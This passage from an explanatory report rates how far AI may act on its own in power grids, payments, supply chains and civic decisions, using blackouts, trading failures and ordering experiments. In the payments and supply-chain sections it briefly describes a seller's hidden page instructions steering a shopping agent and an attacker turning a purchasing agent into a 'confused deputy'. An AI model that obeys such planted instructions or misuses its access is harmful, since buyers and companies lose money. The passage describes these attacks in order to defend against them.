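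Spain's grid operator rejected the criticism of the country's grid management, saying "Red Eléctrica did not fail," according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The panel did not assign legal responsibility.

The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically. This strongly supports letting fast functions run without a person's approval, but it only weakly supports using AI for them, because a conventional controller can connect a reactor when the voltage passes a set limit. ENTSO-E describes the solutions as "already technically feasible". AI could have been more useful earlier in the day. Voltage had varied unusually since the morning, so a system that detected this pattern might have given operators an hour or more to prepare.

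Restarting the grids took much longer than their collapse. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 am, almost 12 hours after the blackout began, and Spain's at about 4 am, after 15 and a half hours. Crews first try to start some power stations without outside electricity and build small working grids around them. This failed in several Spanish regions, which had to wait for electricity from their neighbours. Some phone systems at power stations and local grid companies also failed, according to POWER Magazine. This is a reason not to plan a restart around AI that needs a working data network.

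### What engineers can switch back on

People can often undo a wrong switching action quickly. In December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, although the companies' control computers took far longer to repair.

Switching can also destroy equipment. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory disconnected a diesel generator from a test grid and reconnected it a moment later, when it was out of step with the grid. After they repeated this a few times, the generator was smoking and unusable. Engineers usually prevent this with a relay that blocks a breaker from closing until both sides are in step. Closing a breaker may therefore be restorable when such a relay is working and irreversible when it is not.

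Large transformers are the hardest equipment to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. A company with a spare or another route for the power can restore supply much sooner, so operators should rate the loss of each transformer separately.

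Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, a rise of 28% over the normal rate. Some were from accidents, but most were from disease. A blackout can cause deaths, which cannot be undone, even if every machine survives and the power is back within a day or two. Any function that could black out a large city therefore belongs in the "neither" column unless a tested safeguard would stop the error first.

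### Attackers and appliances

An attacker can disturb a power grid without breaking into the company that runs it. In *BlackIoT* (2018), Soltan, Mittal and Poor simulated an attacker taking over internet-connected air conditioners and heaters and switching them all on at once. In a model of Poland's grid at its summer peak, a 1% jump in demand, which would take about 210,000 air conditioners, set off a cascade that disconnected 263 lines and 86% of demand.

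Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* with a more detailed model of a large North American grid, including its protective devices. They found that such an attack could split the grid or force some power cuts, but that blacking out the whole grid would be extremely hard. Their model is probably closer to how a well-protected grid behaves, though the Spanish blackout showed that protective devices don't always work together as planned.

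The study is relevant to ordinary AI as well as to attacks. Companies already use software to control many home batteries, car chargers and water heaters together. One water heater has little effect on the grid, but a million drawing 3 kilowatts each use 3,000 megawatts, which equals the largest sudden loss that continental Europe's grid holds reserves for. The operator should therefore rate how critical the whole group of devices under one model or one login is, and cap how much demand that group can shift in a few minutes.

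Attackers also use AI. In August 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers in energy and other sectors, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The scripts were disguised as monitoring tools, and the agencies thought the hackers were probably scouting to prepare for later disruption (The Record, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*).

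On 5 December 2026 the FBI issued a broader warning that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October, according to a statement quoted by Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The tools automate every step from the first scan to the theft of data, according to Constantin (2026) in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The FBI named no victims and did not single out power grids.

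The FBI wants basic containment, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating computers, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. That makes sense in a power company's offices, where someone loses an hour's work if a laptop is wrongly isolated. It is riskier in the control network, where software that isolates a control room from its substations leaves operators unable to see the state of the grid, as FirstEnergy's were in 2003. In that network, only engineers should choose what a device may cut off automatically, and they should test that the grid keeps running after the cut-off.

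### A tier for each function

The ratings below are judgements for a large grid, based on the decision table and its rules. A small island grid or a network with no spare transformers could need stricter ratings.

Forecasting is rated highly critical because dispatch, which is also highly critical, depends on it, but a fallback can lower forecasting's rating. If the AI's forecast differs too much from a conventional one, the software uses the conventional one and alerts the operator. Reserves then cover most of the remaining error until the next forecast.

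Dispatch needs more care than its level suggests. An operator who approved a new plan every five minutes would make 288 approvals a day and would soon stop reading the plans. The conventional program should issue the routine instructions, and the AI should propose occasional changes. Before a line is switched, a conventional program should confirm that the grid would survive both the change and the later loss of any one line or power station.

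An engineer who uses AI at level 2 to help work out a conventional device's settings should personally test and enter them. A wrong setting may have no effect for years and then disconnect a power station when the grid most needs it.

| Function | Criticality | If AI gets it wrong | Highest level for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting faulty lines | High | Neither | None; conventional relay |
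| Controlling frequency | High | Neither | None; conventional controller |
| Switching reactors to control voltage | High | Neither | None; conventional controller |
| Forecasting demand, wind and sun | Moderate, with the fallback | Restorable | 5, with the fallback tested |
| Changing the dispatch plan | High | Restorable, if operators have time to correct it | 4 |
| Switching lines to relieve overloads | High | Restorable, if the conventional check works | 4; otherwise 2 |
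| Scheduling tomorrow's power stations | High | Restorable | 4 |
| Controlling home batteries and heaters | Low, below the cap | Compensable | 5, with a cap on total megawatts |
| Sorting inspection photographs | Moderate | Restorable | 5, with an independent check for missed defects |
| Postponing repairs to a large transformer | High | Neither | 2 |
| Reconnecting customers after a line fault | High | Restorable | 4 |
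| Choosing which districts lose power in a shortage | High | Neither | 2 |
| Restarting the grid after a blackout | High | Neither | 2 |
| Isolating office computers during an attack | Moderate | Restorable | 5, with an independent check |
| Isolating control computers during an attack | High | Neither | 2; conventional device if it can't wait |

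## Payments

Laws and contracts determine whether a bank transfer may be reversed, whereas they can't undo physical damage such as a burnt-out transformer. Money in a bank is only an entry in the bank's records, so staff could undo almost any transfer by changing two numbers if the rules allowed it. An operator therefore has to read the rules of the system that carries a payment to rate how reversible it is.

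Those rules also protect whoever receives the money. A shop that has shipped a camera wants to know that the buyer can't take the payment back a week later. If the buyer's bank does take it back, the loss moves from the buyer to the shop.

### Who can reverse a payment

| Payment | Who can reverse it | For how long | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder's bank, under the card network's rules | Usually 120 days | The shop, or the card's issuer if the buyer passed an extra identity check |
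| Instant transfer (Britain) | Nobody without the recipient's consent | Final within seconds; 13 months to claim a refund for a scam | The two banks for most scams; the customer for a mistake |
| Large transfer between banks | Nobody, though a court can order the recipient to pay it back | Final once it settles | The sender, unless the recipient returns it |
| Bitcoin | Nobody in practice | Practically final after about an hour | The sender |

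In a *chargeback*, the cardholder's bank takes a card payment back from a shop. The cardholder might complain that a thief used the card or that an order never arrived. The shop can contest the claim, and if its bank and the cardholder's bank can't agree, the card network decides.

Instant transfers have no equivalent, but governments have softened the consequences. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending one, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. This compensates the victim without reversing the transfer. Brazil's central bank came closer to reversing the transfer itself. Victims of fraud on Pix, its instant payment system, have 80 days to ask for their money back, and the receiving bank can freeze whatever is still in the account. Neither scheme covers a customer who types the wrong account number,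 and they probably wouldn't cover an AI agent's honest mistake either.

Banks have good reason to want large transfers to be final. A bank that receives £500 million in the morning may have passed it on by noon, and reversing the first payment could leave the later ones without funds.

Mistaken payments can be hard to reverse. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them about $900 million. Three people had approved the payment, but they misunderstood which boxes to tick in the software. Some lenders kept about $500 million, and a judge ruled in 2021 that they were entitled to it. An appeals court overturned that ruling more than two years after the mistake.

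In February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit also approved a payment they had misunderstood. Attackers had altered the approval screen to make the transfer look routine, and took about $1.5 billion. Citibank's money had gone to known firms that a court could order to repay it, but most of Bybit's had gone to thieves.

Even in a cryptocurrency, whether a payment is final depends partly on what users choose. In 2016, most users of Ethereum agreed to change its software so that investors could recover stolen funds. A minority refused and kept running the old ledger, on which the theft was never reversed.

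### The functions inside a payment

**Scoring for fraud.** Software estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, usually in a fraction of a second. Banks have used neural networks for this since the 1990s. Even a good model raises many false alarms, because fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million daily transfers are fraudulent, and its model flags 90% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 900 fraudulent transfers and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of the flagged transfers are fraudulent.

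A block on a bank account, like a stopped benefit payment, can be lifted quickly but can do lasting harm while it is in place. A bank should therefore rate a block that lasts an afternoon separately from one that lasts until somebody complains.

When an AI agent starts a purchase, it chooses a product and a seller and asks to pay. The harm from a mistake is usually limited to the price, and a buyer who paid by card may get the money back.

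**Releasing a large settlement.** The bank sends an irrevocable instruction that could exceed what it can afford to lose.

**Changing the ledger.** The ledger is the record of who owns what. Accountants correct a wrong entry by adding a second one that cancels it, so the mistake is easy to reverse, but its consequences may not be. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system that could show shortfalls that didn't exist. Some of them went to prison, which correcting the accounts could not undo.

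### How agents pay in 2026

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents inside ChatGPT that can browse, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on 2 December the company opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, after first limiting them to a $100 plan.

A Dot can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November for American subscribers to the more expensive plan. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the payment with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

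This is level 4, and approval is probably more useful here than in many offices, because shoppers know what they want to buy. OpenAI requires approval for every purchase, and the card's protection still applies to "eligible disputes" (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). But a buyer who approved the wrong camera can't easily claim that the payment was fraudulent. OpenAI also expects users to delegate more over time (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

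Delegating more requires some way to state in advance what the agent may spend. Several companies have published protocols, which are shared technical rules for agents, shops and banks:

| Protocol | Developed by | How it limits or identifies the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | The user signs a digital "mandate" for a particular basket, or for any purchase that meets stated conditions |
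| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | A payment token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount, until it expires |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | A substitute card number is tied to a particular agent |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Signed messages help a shop tell an approved agent from a hostile bot |
| x402 | Coinbase | A website quotes a price and the agent pays at once, often in digital dollars; the wallet's owner has to set any limit |

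With AP2, a user could sign a mandate for "running shoes, size 42, under €100, by Friday" and let the agent buy them at level 5, within those limits, while the user is away. The signature is good evidence of what the user agreed to, which helps in a dispute, but it isn't evidence that the shoes are good. A dishonest seller could also hide instructions on its page that steer the agent to a bad pair at €99. The mandate is useful mainly because it caps the loss. Under the decision table's third rule, the cap counts only if the bank, the card network or the shop enforces it.

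The industry hasn't settled on one protocol for AI agents and probably never will, according to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026). *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reports that about two dozen firms formed a group in August to standardise authorisation and risk management. Customers may be slower to change, since *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) found that many shoppers still want to make the final click themselves.

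When agents pay each other, no person can approve each payment. Mastercard treats rapid, tiny payments between agents separately from shopping, according to EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce* (2026). An agent that paid one cent ten times a second would spend €8,640 a day, so the total needs a limit too, as it did for the agent that orders spare parts.

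### Two cases of speed and repair

Share trading has a longer record of fast software going wrong than payments by AI agents do. The two cases below did not involve today's kind of AI, but both show what happens when software moves money faster than the owners can follow.

On 6 May 2010, a program began selling 75,000 futures contracts linked to American share prices. It set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Other programs passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and so made the first program sell faster. Within minutes share prices plunged, some briefly to a cent, and then mostly recovered.

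After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 pm price, according to an early account by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they cancelled more than 20,000 trades but let many others at badly depressed prices stand. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $17, for example, did not get it back, because that price was less than 60% away.

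Exchanges also created uncertainty by deciding only afterwards which trades to cancel. The official report, quoted by Benzinga, found that such uncertainty can make people less willing to trade, which is especially harmful in a falling market. Regulators approved clearer thresholds for cancelling trades later that year.

Those thresholds affected Knight Capital, an American broker, on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. An old program on the eighth no longer counted how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

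Before the market opened, 97 automatic emails mentioned an error, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up as the market opened but couldn't tell where they came from. They tried removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old program too. In terms of the intervention window, the detection delay *D* was short, but the judging time *J* was ruinously long.

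The account where the trades piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. If it had, the limit would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand the fault. The exchanges cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest, and Knight had to bear the loss on the rest.

### When many firms rely on similar models

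Central banks worry that AI could make many firms make mistakes at the same time. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, found that most authorities were only beginning to monitor the financial sector's dependence on a few AI suppliers.

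The Bank of England is concerned about AI agents in payments as well as trading, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that trading agents could amplify market swings if they react in unison, and that new regulation may be necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report*, published in November 2026, adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups.

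The arguments that many AI payment systems could fail together are mostly hypothetical, and no public case shows it happening. But a failure at a shared supplier has already interrupted several banks at once, in the AWS outage of October 2025. Suppose four banks each issue a fifth of a country's cards, and one bank's fraud model starts refusing every supermarket payment. A fifth of the cards stop working at supermarkets, and many shoppers can use another card. If all four banks use the same model and install the same faulty update, four-fifths of the cards stop working there, and a second card is much less likely to help. A bank should know which other banks use its supplier, and its fallback should not come from that supplier.

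### Speed against delay

The main argument for autonomy is that people are too slow to review payments. Thieves often move stolen money through several accounts within minutes, and a shopper at a till won't wait for a reviewer. A bank with 10 million card payments a day would need about 11,500 reviewers to check each one at the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers.

The argument for delaying payments is that a bank can easily cancel one before it leaves. British banks may hold a transfer for up to four working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In February 2016, hackers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to move $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank. The Fed carried out five and held up the other 30, partly because an address contained the word "Jupiter", which also appeared on a sanctions list. The match was luck, but the delay gave people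 time to ask questions and saved about $850 million. Even a very short delay can help against software. In the 2010 crash, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

The two arguments can be compared in money for the flagged transfers in the fraud-scoring example. Suppose the average fraud is £2,000. Holding a transfer for a day while the customer confirms it costs £5 and stops only 60% of the fraud, because some victims will insist the payment is genuine. Blocking the whole account for a week stops all of the fraud but costs an honest customer £300.

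| What the bank does with a flagged transfer | Average fraud loss | Average cost of the measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets it through | £165 | £0 | £165 |
| Holds it for a day | £66 | £5 | £71 |
| Blocks the account for a week | £0 | £275 | £275 |

With these invented numbers, the hold is clearly the best option, and software can impose it in time. The case for acting quickly is therefore strong for holding transfers but weak for sending them, because an AI system that wrongly holds a transfer usually causes a day's inconvenience, while one that wrongly sends it may lose the money for good.

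But holding a payment can cause harm. A family can lose a house if the deposit arrives late, and a bank waiting for £500 million may be unable to make its own payments. Customers need a quick way to reach someone who can release a hold, and banks should check large settlements before the day's deadline.

### A tier for each function

The levels below assume a large retail bank and follow the decision table. Fraud scoring would rate high without a fallback, because one bad update could make the bank refuse millions of payments. If the share of payments refused suddenly doubles, a separate program should switch the bank back to its older rules.

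| Function | Criticality | If AI gets it wrong | Highest level for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring payments for fraud | Moderate, with the fallback | Restorable | 5, with an independent check on refusals |
| Holding a suspicious transfer for up to a day | Moderate | Restorable, if staff can release it quickly | 5, with an independent check |
| Blocking an account until staff review it the same day | Moderate | Restorable | 5, with an independent check |
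| Closing an account | Moderate | Neither | 4 |
| Buying by card within a signed mandate | Low | Compensable | 5, with a spending cap |
| Buying by card above the cap | Moderate | Compensable | 4 |
| Tiny payments between agents | Low | Neither | 5, with daily limits on their number and total |
| Sending an instant transfer to a new recipient | Moderate | Neither | 4 |
| Releasing a large settlement | High | Neither | 2 |
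| Adding a correction to the ledger | High | Restorable, if a nightly check would catch it | 4 |
| Deleting or rewriting past ledger entries | High | Neither | None; nobody should have this permission |

Conventional software releases many large settlements when the instruction exactly matches a customer's order, and it can continue to do so. When AI helps prepare a large settlement, the mistake by Citibank's three approvers is a good reason to stay at level 2 rather than level 4.

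New rules could change some of these levels even if the AI stayed the same. If a government required banks to hold instant transfers to new recipients for 24 hours and let senders cancel them during that time, a wrong transfer would become restorable. The table would then permit level 5 if an independent check could also cancel the transfer. However, honest recipients would have to wait a day for their money, a delay that instant payments were meant to remove.

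## Supply chains

A company can often cancel an order for free until the supplier acts on it. After that, the goods are on a truck or half-built in a factory, and somebody has to pay for them. An operator therefore needs to know when each order passes this point, and whether another supplier sells the same goods in case the order goes wrong.

### Five functions

| Function | When people can no longer cancel it | Goods with no ready substitute |
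|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | When somebody places an order based on the forecast | Depends on the order that follows |
| Reordering stock | When the supplier ships the goods or starts making them to order | Parts built to one customer's design |
| Choosing suppliers | When both sides sign; switching back can take months | Parts that only one factory has the tools or approval to make |
| Routing | When the truck or ship leaves, although it can sometimes change course | Goods that spoil on a detour, such as vaccines and blood |
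| Releasing medicines | When a patient takes a dose | Drugs with a single approved manufacturer |

Mistakes with ordinary goods are easy to fix. If an AI agent orders too many cardboard boxes, the warehouse can use them next month, and if it orders too few, another supplier can deliver more tomorrow. Mistakes are harder to fix when a part comes from a single supplier. Manufacturing Digital's *JLR* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) told suppliers it would stop making two Range Rover models until 8 April, reportedly because of a fire at a supplier in Norway.

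Releasing a medicine is the hardest of the five to undo, because a recall can bring back unopened boxes but not tablets that patients have already swallowed. In the European Union, a qualified person has to certify each batch before it goes on sale.

### The bullwhip effect

A small change in what customers buy can cause much larger changes in what factories make. This is the *bullwhip effect*, named for how a flick of the wrist becomes a large wave at the end of a whip.

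Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each keep one week's sales in stock. Customers buy 100 bottles of shampoo a week, then 110 a week from week 2. For simplicity, every order arrives in the week the buyer places it. In week 2 the shop has to replace the 110 bottles it sold and add 10 to its stock, so it orders 120. The wholesaler's sales have risen by 20, so it orders 120 + 20 = 140. The factory's sales have risen by 40, so it makes 140 + 40 = 180.

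| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

Sales rose by 10%, but the factory raised its output by 80% and then cut it to 40% below the original level. If each firm keeps *w* weeks of stock, the first jump grows by a factor of 1 + *w* at every stage. With two weeks of stock, the factory's output would rise by 10% × 3³, or 270%.

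Every firm here follows a sensible rule, but the wholesaler and the factory react to their customers' orders without knowing that part of the increase is a one-off purchase of extra stock. Delays make the effect worse, because people tend to forget goods they have ordered but not yet received, and order them again.

### Language models in the Beer Game

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the Beer Game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much to order. They pay for holding stock and for filling orders late, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

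*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which language models filled all four roles and their costs were compared with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Older models' costs were about twice the students'. Without any special help, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, were 77% lower.

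The researchers then ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each model. The customers and instructions never changed, but the costs did:

| Model | Average cost | Cost of the worst run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 |

Judging from the percentages, the students' average cost was roughly 6,000 to 7,000. So GPT-5 mini did better than the students on average, but its worst run cost more than a typical student game.

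Orders varied little at the retailer and most at the distributor and the factory. They varied even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents were creating a bullwhip effect of their own. Asking the model 100 times and using its most common answer didn't fix this. A budget that limited each agent's orders reduced average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama, which is good evidence for spending caps. Training worked better still when it used costs from all four firms, but extreme orders continued when each agent learned only from its own firm's costs. Real firms seldom show each other their costs, so training on shared costs may be hard to use outside a single company.

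Newer models have the same problem. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models from 2026 in a similar game, with and without a fire at the supplier's plant. The variance of the supplier's orders was 13 to 179 times the variance of customer demand. A simple rule of ordering whatever the customer had just ordered produced almost no amplification unless the fire interfered. When Amar repeated games with identical customer demand, one supplier's ratio of order variance to demand variance ranged from 8 to 134 across games. The study has no human results for comparison yet, and its three demand patterns are too few to rank the models.

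Amar also found that her software had recorded failed calls to a model as orders of zero. A real purchasing system could make the same mistake, and a supplier would see only that its customer had stopped buying. Purchasing software should treat a missing answer as a fault and alert someone.

In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested larger models. Their chain runs from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, all four firms learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15 the forecast changes to 70% or 30%, and on day 17 the port either closes for three days or stays open. Orders take four days to arrive and can't be canceled, so the importer has to stock up before the more informative forecast comes.

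The researchers compared the models with a conventional formula, which tops up stock to a fixed target, and with a rule estimated from how people play the Beer Game. The formula and the rule both raised the importer's target in proportion to the risk.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Average change in cost due to the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional formula | 593 | −2 |
| Human-like rule | 1,284 | −6 |
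| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |

The increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance, but both Claude models did worse with the warnings in all 10 demand patterns. Three of the four models ordered far more extra stock than the formula did. Even when the port closed, the warnings didn't measurably reduce any model's costs.

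All four models cost less than the human-like rule and more than the formula. They ran with little reasoning effort, so they might do better with more. A company considering an agent for routine reordering should still compare it with a formula as well as with its staff. Unlike the formula, an agent can read a news report or a supplier's email, so it could suggest changes to the formula's targets and leave the formula to place the orders.

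### An agent with too many permissions

An agent that chooses suppliers can also give an intruder a way into contracts and payments, as in the spare-parts example. The attack in that example comes from a hypothetical scenario by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. In the scenario, a company gives its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to avoid delays, and checks those permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output.

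An attacker who takes over one of the agent's tools then only has to send the agent carefully worded requests. Security engineers call an agent exploited this way a *confused deputy*, a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

The company should give the agent a separate login with few permissions and check those permissions at every request. If an email announces a change to a supplier's bank details, an employee should confirm it by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had, because an attacker may have written the email.

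### How a stoppage reaches small suppliers

In late August 2025, hackers attacked JLR, which shut down its computer systems and stopped production worldwide. A loose group of cybercriminals took credit, but investigators now suspect Russian hackers, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026). The case shows what happens to suppliers when a large customer suddenly stops buying.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), an independent British body that rates cyber incidents, estimated that the incident at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the United Kingdom £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. JLR's British factories stopped for about five weeks and lost £108 million a week. According to the Office for National Statistics, British vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September, enough to account for the whole 0.1% fall in GDP that month.

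More than 5,000 British organisations lost money. JLR has nearly 1,000 direct suppliers, and thousands of smaller firms supply those. The Record reported that Autins, a supplier with 148 employees, delayed and cancelled orders for raw materials, which passed the stoppage on to its own suppliers.

Small firms further up the chain tend to have fewer customers and less money to survive on, as the University of Salford explained in a comment on JLR's later job cuts. Suppose a workshop sells only to JLR's suppliers, has £400,000 in the bank and pays £100,000 a week in wages, rent and loan repayments. It runs out of money after four weeks, a week before JLR restarts.

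The Greater Birmingham, Coventry & Warwickshire, and Black Country Chambers of Commerce surveyed 84 firms in late September, most of them in JLR's supply chain. Their *Support for SMEs Impacted by the Jaguar Land Rover Cyber-Attack* (2025) reported that 35% had cut hours or told staff not to work, 14% had made people redundant, and 18% wanted protection from insolvency law until the crisis passed. The survey was small and quick, and the worst-hit firms may have been more likely to reply, but many firms also told the chambers that they were running out of cash.

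The government responded by guaranteeing a £1.5 billion loan to JLR. In a ministerial statement to Parliament, *Jaguar Land Rover*, McDonald (2025) said the company supports about 34,000 British jobs directly and 120,000 in its supply chain. Ministers intended the money to reach suppliers too, but Liam Byrne, an MP, said it was unclear how it would help the suppliers' own suppliers (BBC, *More government help might be needed for JLR, says MP*). The Business and Trade Committee asked in its *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to Government financial support* (2025) why the government had chosen a loan guarantee over direct help for those firms.

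The £1.9 billion estimate assumes that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent, so bankruptcies among them would have raised the cost. Those bankruptcies would also have been much harder to reverse than the shutdown, because a workshop that has sold its machines and lost its staff can't reopen just because JLR restarts production and orders return. An operator that counts only its own losses when it rates a system will miss this harm. Even without a cyberattack, an AI ordering agent that wrongly stops buying for five weeks could bankrupt a small supplier.

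### When many firms make the same mistake

A firm usually fixes an ordering mistake with other firms' help. It sells surplus stock to one, borrows a missing part from another or hires a third firm's trucks. If all of them have made the same mistake, none has the spare capacity to help the others.

Suppose 100 hospitals each use 100 vials of a drug a month, and their wholesaler has 10,500 in stock. One hospital's AI agent misreads a shortage warning and orders 200 vials instead of 100. The wholesaler can cover the extra 100, and the hospital can use them next month.

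Now suppose every hospital uses the same agent and orders 200 vials. If the wholesaler fills orders as they arrive, 52 hospitals get 200, one gets 100 and 47 get none. The total supply is enough for everyone, but much of it is in the wrong hospitals, and some patients may die before anyone moves it. The wholesaler could prevent this by limiting each hospital to its usual 100 until staff have checked the larger orders.

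The warning in this example is realistic, because the US Food and Drug Administration publishes alerts about expected shortages. In *ShortageSim*, Cui and colleagues (2025) simulated how AI buyers respond to such alerts. Joo and colleagues report that early alerts made the buyers more than double their stockpiling while total supply hardly changed.

In Joo and colleagues' tests, the effect of the conventional formula depended heavily on how many firms used it. When only the importer stocked up by the expected shortage, the chain's average cost rose by only 0.9. When all four firms did, it rose by 62.8, more than the 57.7 that the typhoon itself would have cost on average. The wholesaler and retailer had drained the importer's stock before the port closed.

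If many firms use the same AI model, they may all react to news within minutes and in the same way, which makes the model a source of common-mode failure. People also make the same mistake together, as shoppers did with toilet paper in 2020, but they differ in how quickly they hear the news and how much they trust it. Wholesalers, regulators and AI suppliers are better placed than individual firms to watch for common-mode failure, because a firm can't see how many others use its model.

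### A tier for each function

The levels below follow the decision table and assume a large company that buys both ordinary and safety-critical goods. Forecasting is rated moderate because the company can fall back on a conventional forecast, as on the power grid. For ordinary reordering, the purchasing software needs a cap on large orders and an alert for unusually small ones.

As with bank transfers, holding goods back needs less caution than releasing them. An AI system that detects an abnormal temperature reading can hold a batch of medicine without human approval if staff review the hold quickly and hospitals have other stock.

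| Function | Criticality | If AI gets it wrong | Highest level for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Moderate, with the fallback | Restorable | 5, with an independent check |
| Reordering ordinary goods | Low, below the cap | Compensable | 5, with a spending cap |
| Ordering extra stock after a public warning | Moderate | Compensable | 4 |
| Reordering a part that only one factory makes | High | Restorable, if a separate stock check leaves time to order | 4 |
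| Stopping orders from a small supplier | Moderate | Neither | 4 |
| Choosing among approved suppliers of ordinary goods | Low | Compensable | 5, with a spending cap |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Moderate, if a payment limit caps the loss | Neither | 4, after a phone call to the supplier |
| Choosing the only supplier of an essential part | High | Neither | 2 |
| Routing ordinary freight | Low | Compensable | 5, with a spending cap |
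| Routing scarce vaccines or blood | High | Neither | 2 |
| Holding a suspicious batch of medicine | Moderate | Restorable, while other stock lasts | 5, with an independent check |
| Releasing a batch of medicine | High | Neither | 2 |
| Dividing a scarce drug among hospitals | High | Neither | 2 |

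## Civic decisions

Someone whose benefit the state stops can't apply to a different state, whereas a workshop that loses an order can look for another customer. The usual way to undo a civic decision is an appeal, so an operator has to consider whether people will appeal and whether they will win before the harm becomes permanent.

### Clerical steps and decisions on rights

| Area | Clerical step | Decision on rights |
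|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Copying income from a payslip | Stopping payments |
| Policing | Transcribing an interview | Arresting a suspect |
| Courts | Scheduling a hearing | Sentencing a defendant |
| Elections | Printing polling cards | Removing a voter from the roll |
| Law-making | Sorting replies to a consultation | Passing a bill |

People can usually correct a mistake in a clerical step within minutes, but the step still gets a high rating if a decision follows from it automatically. If software sends a court summons to an old address, the defendant misses the hearing and the judge may issue an arrest warrant. In both cases below, a routine records check led to a demand for money.

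### Robodebt

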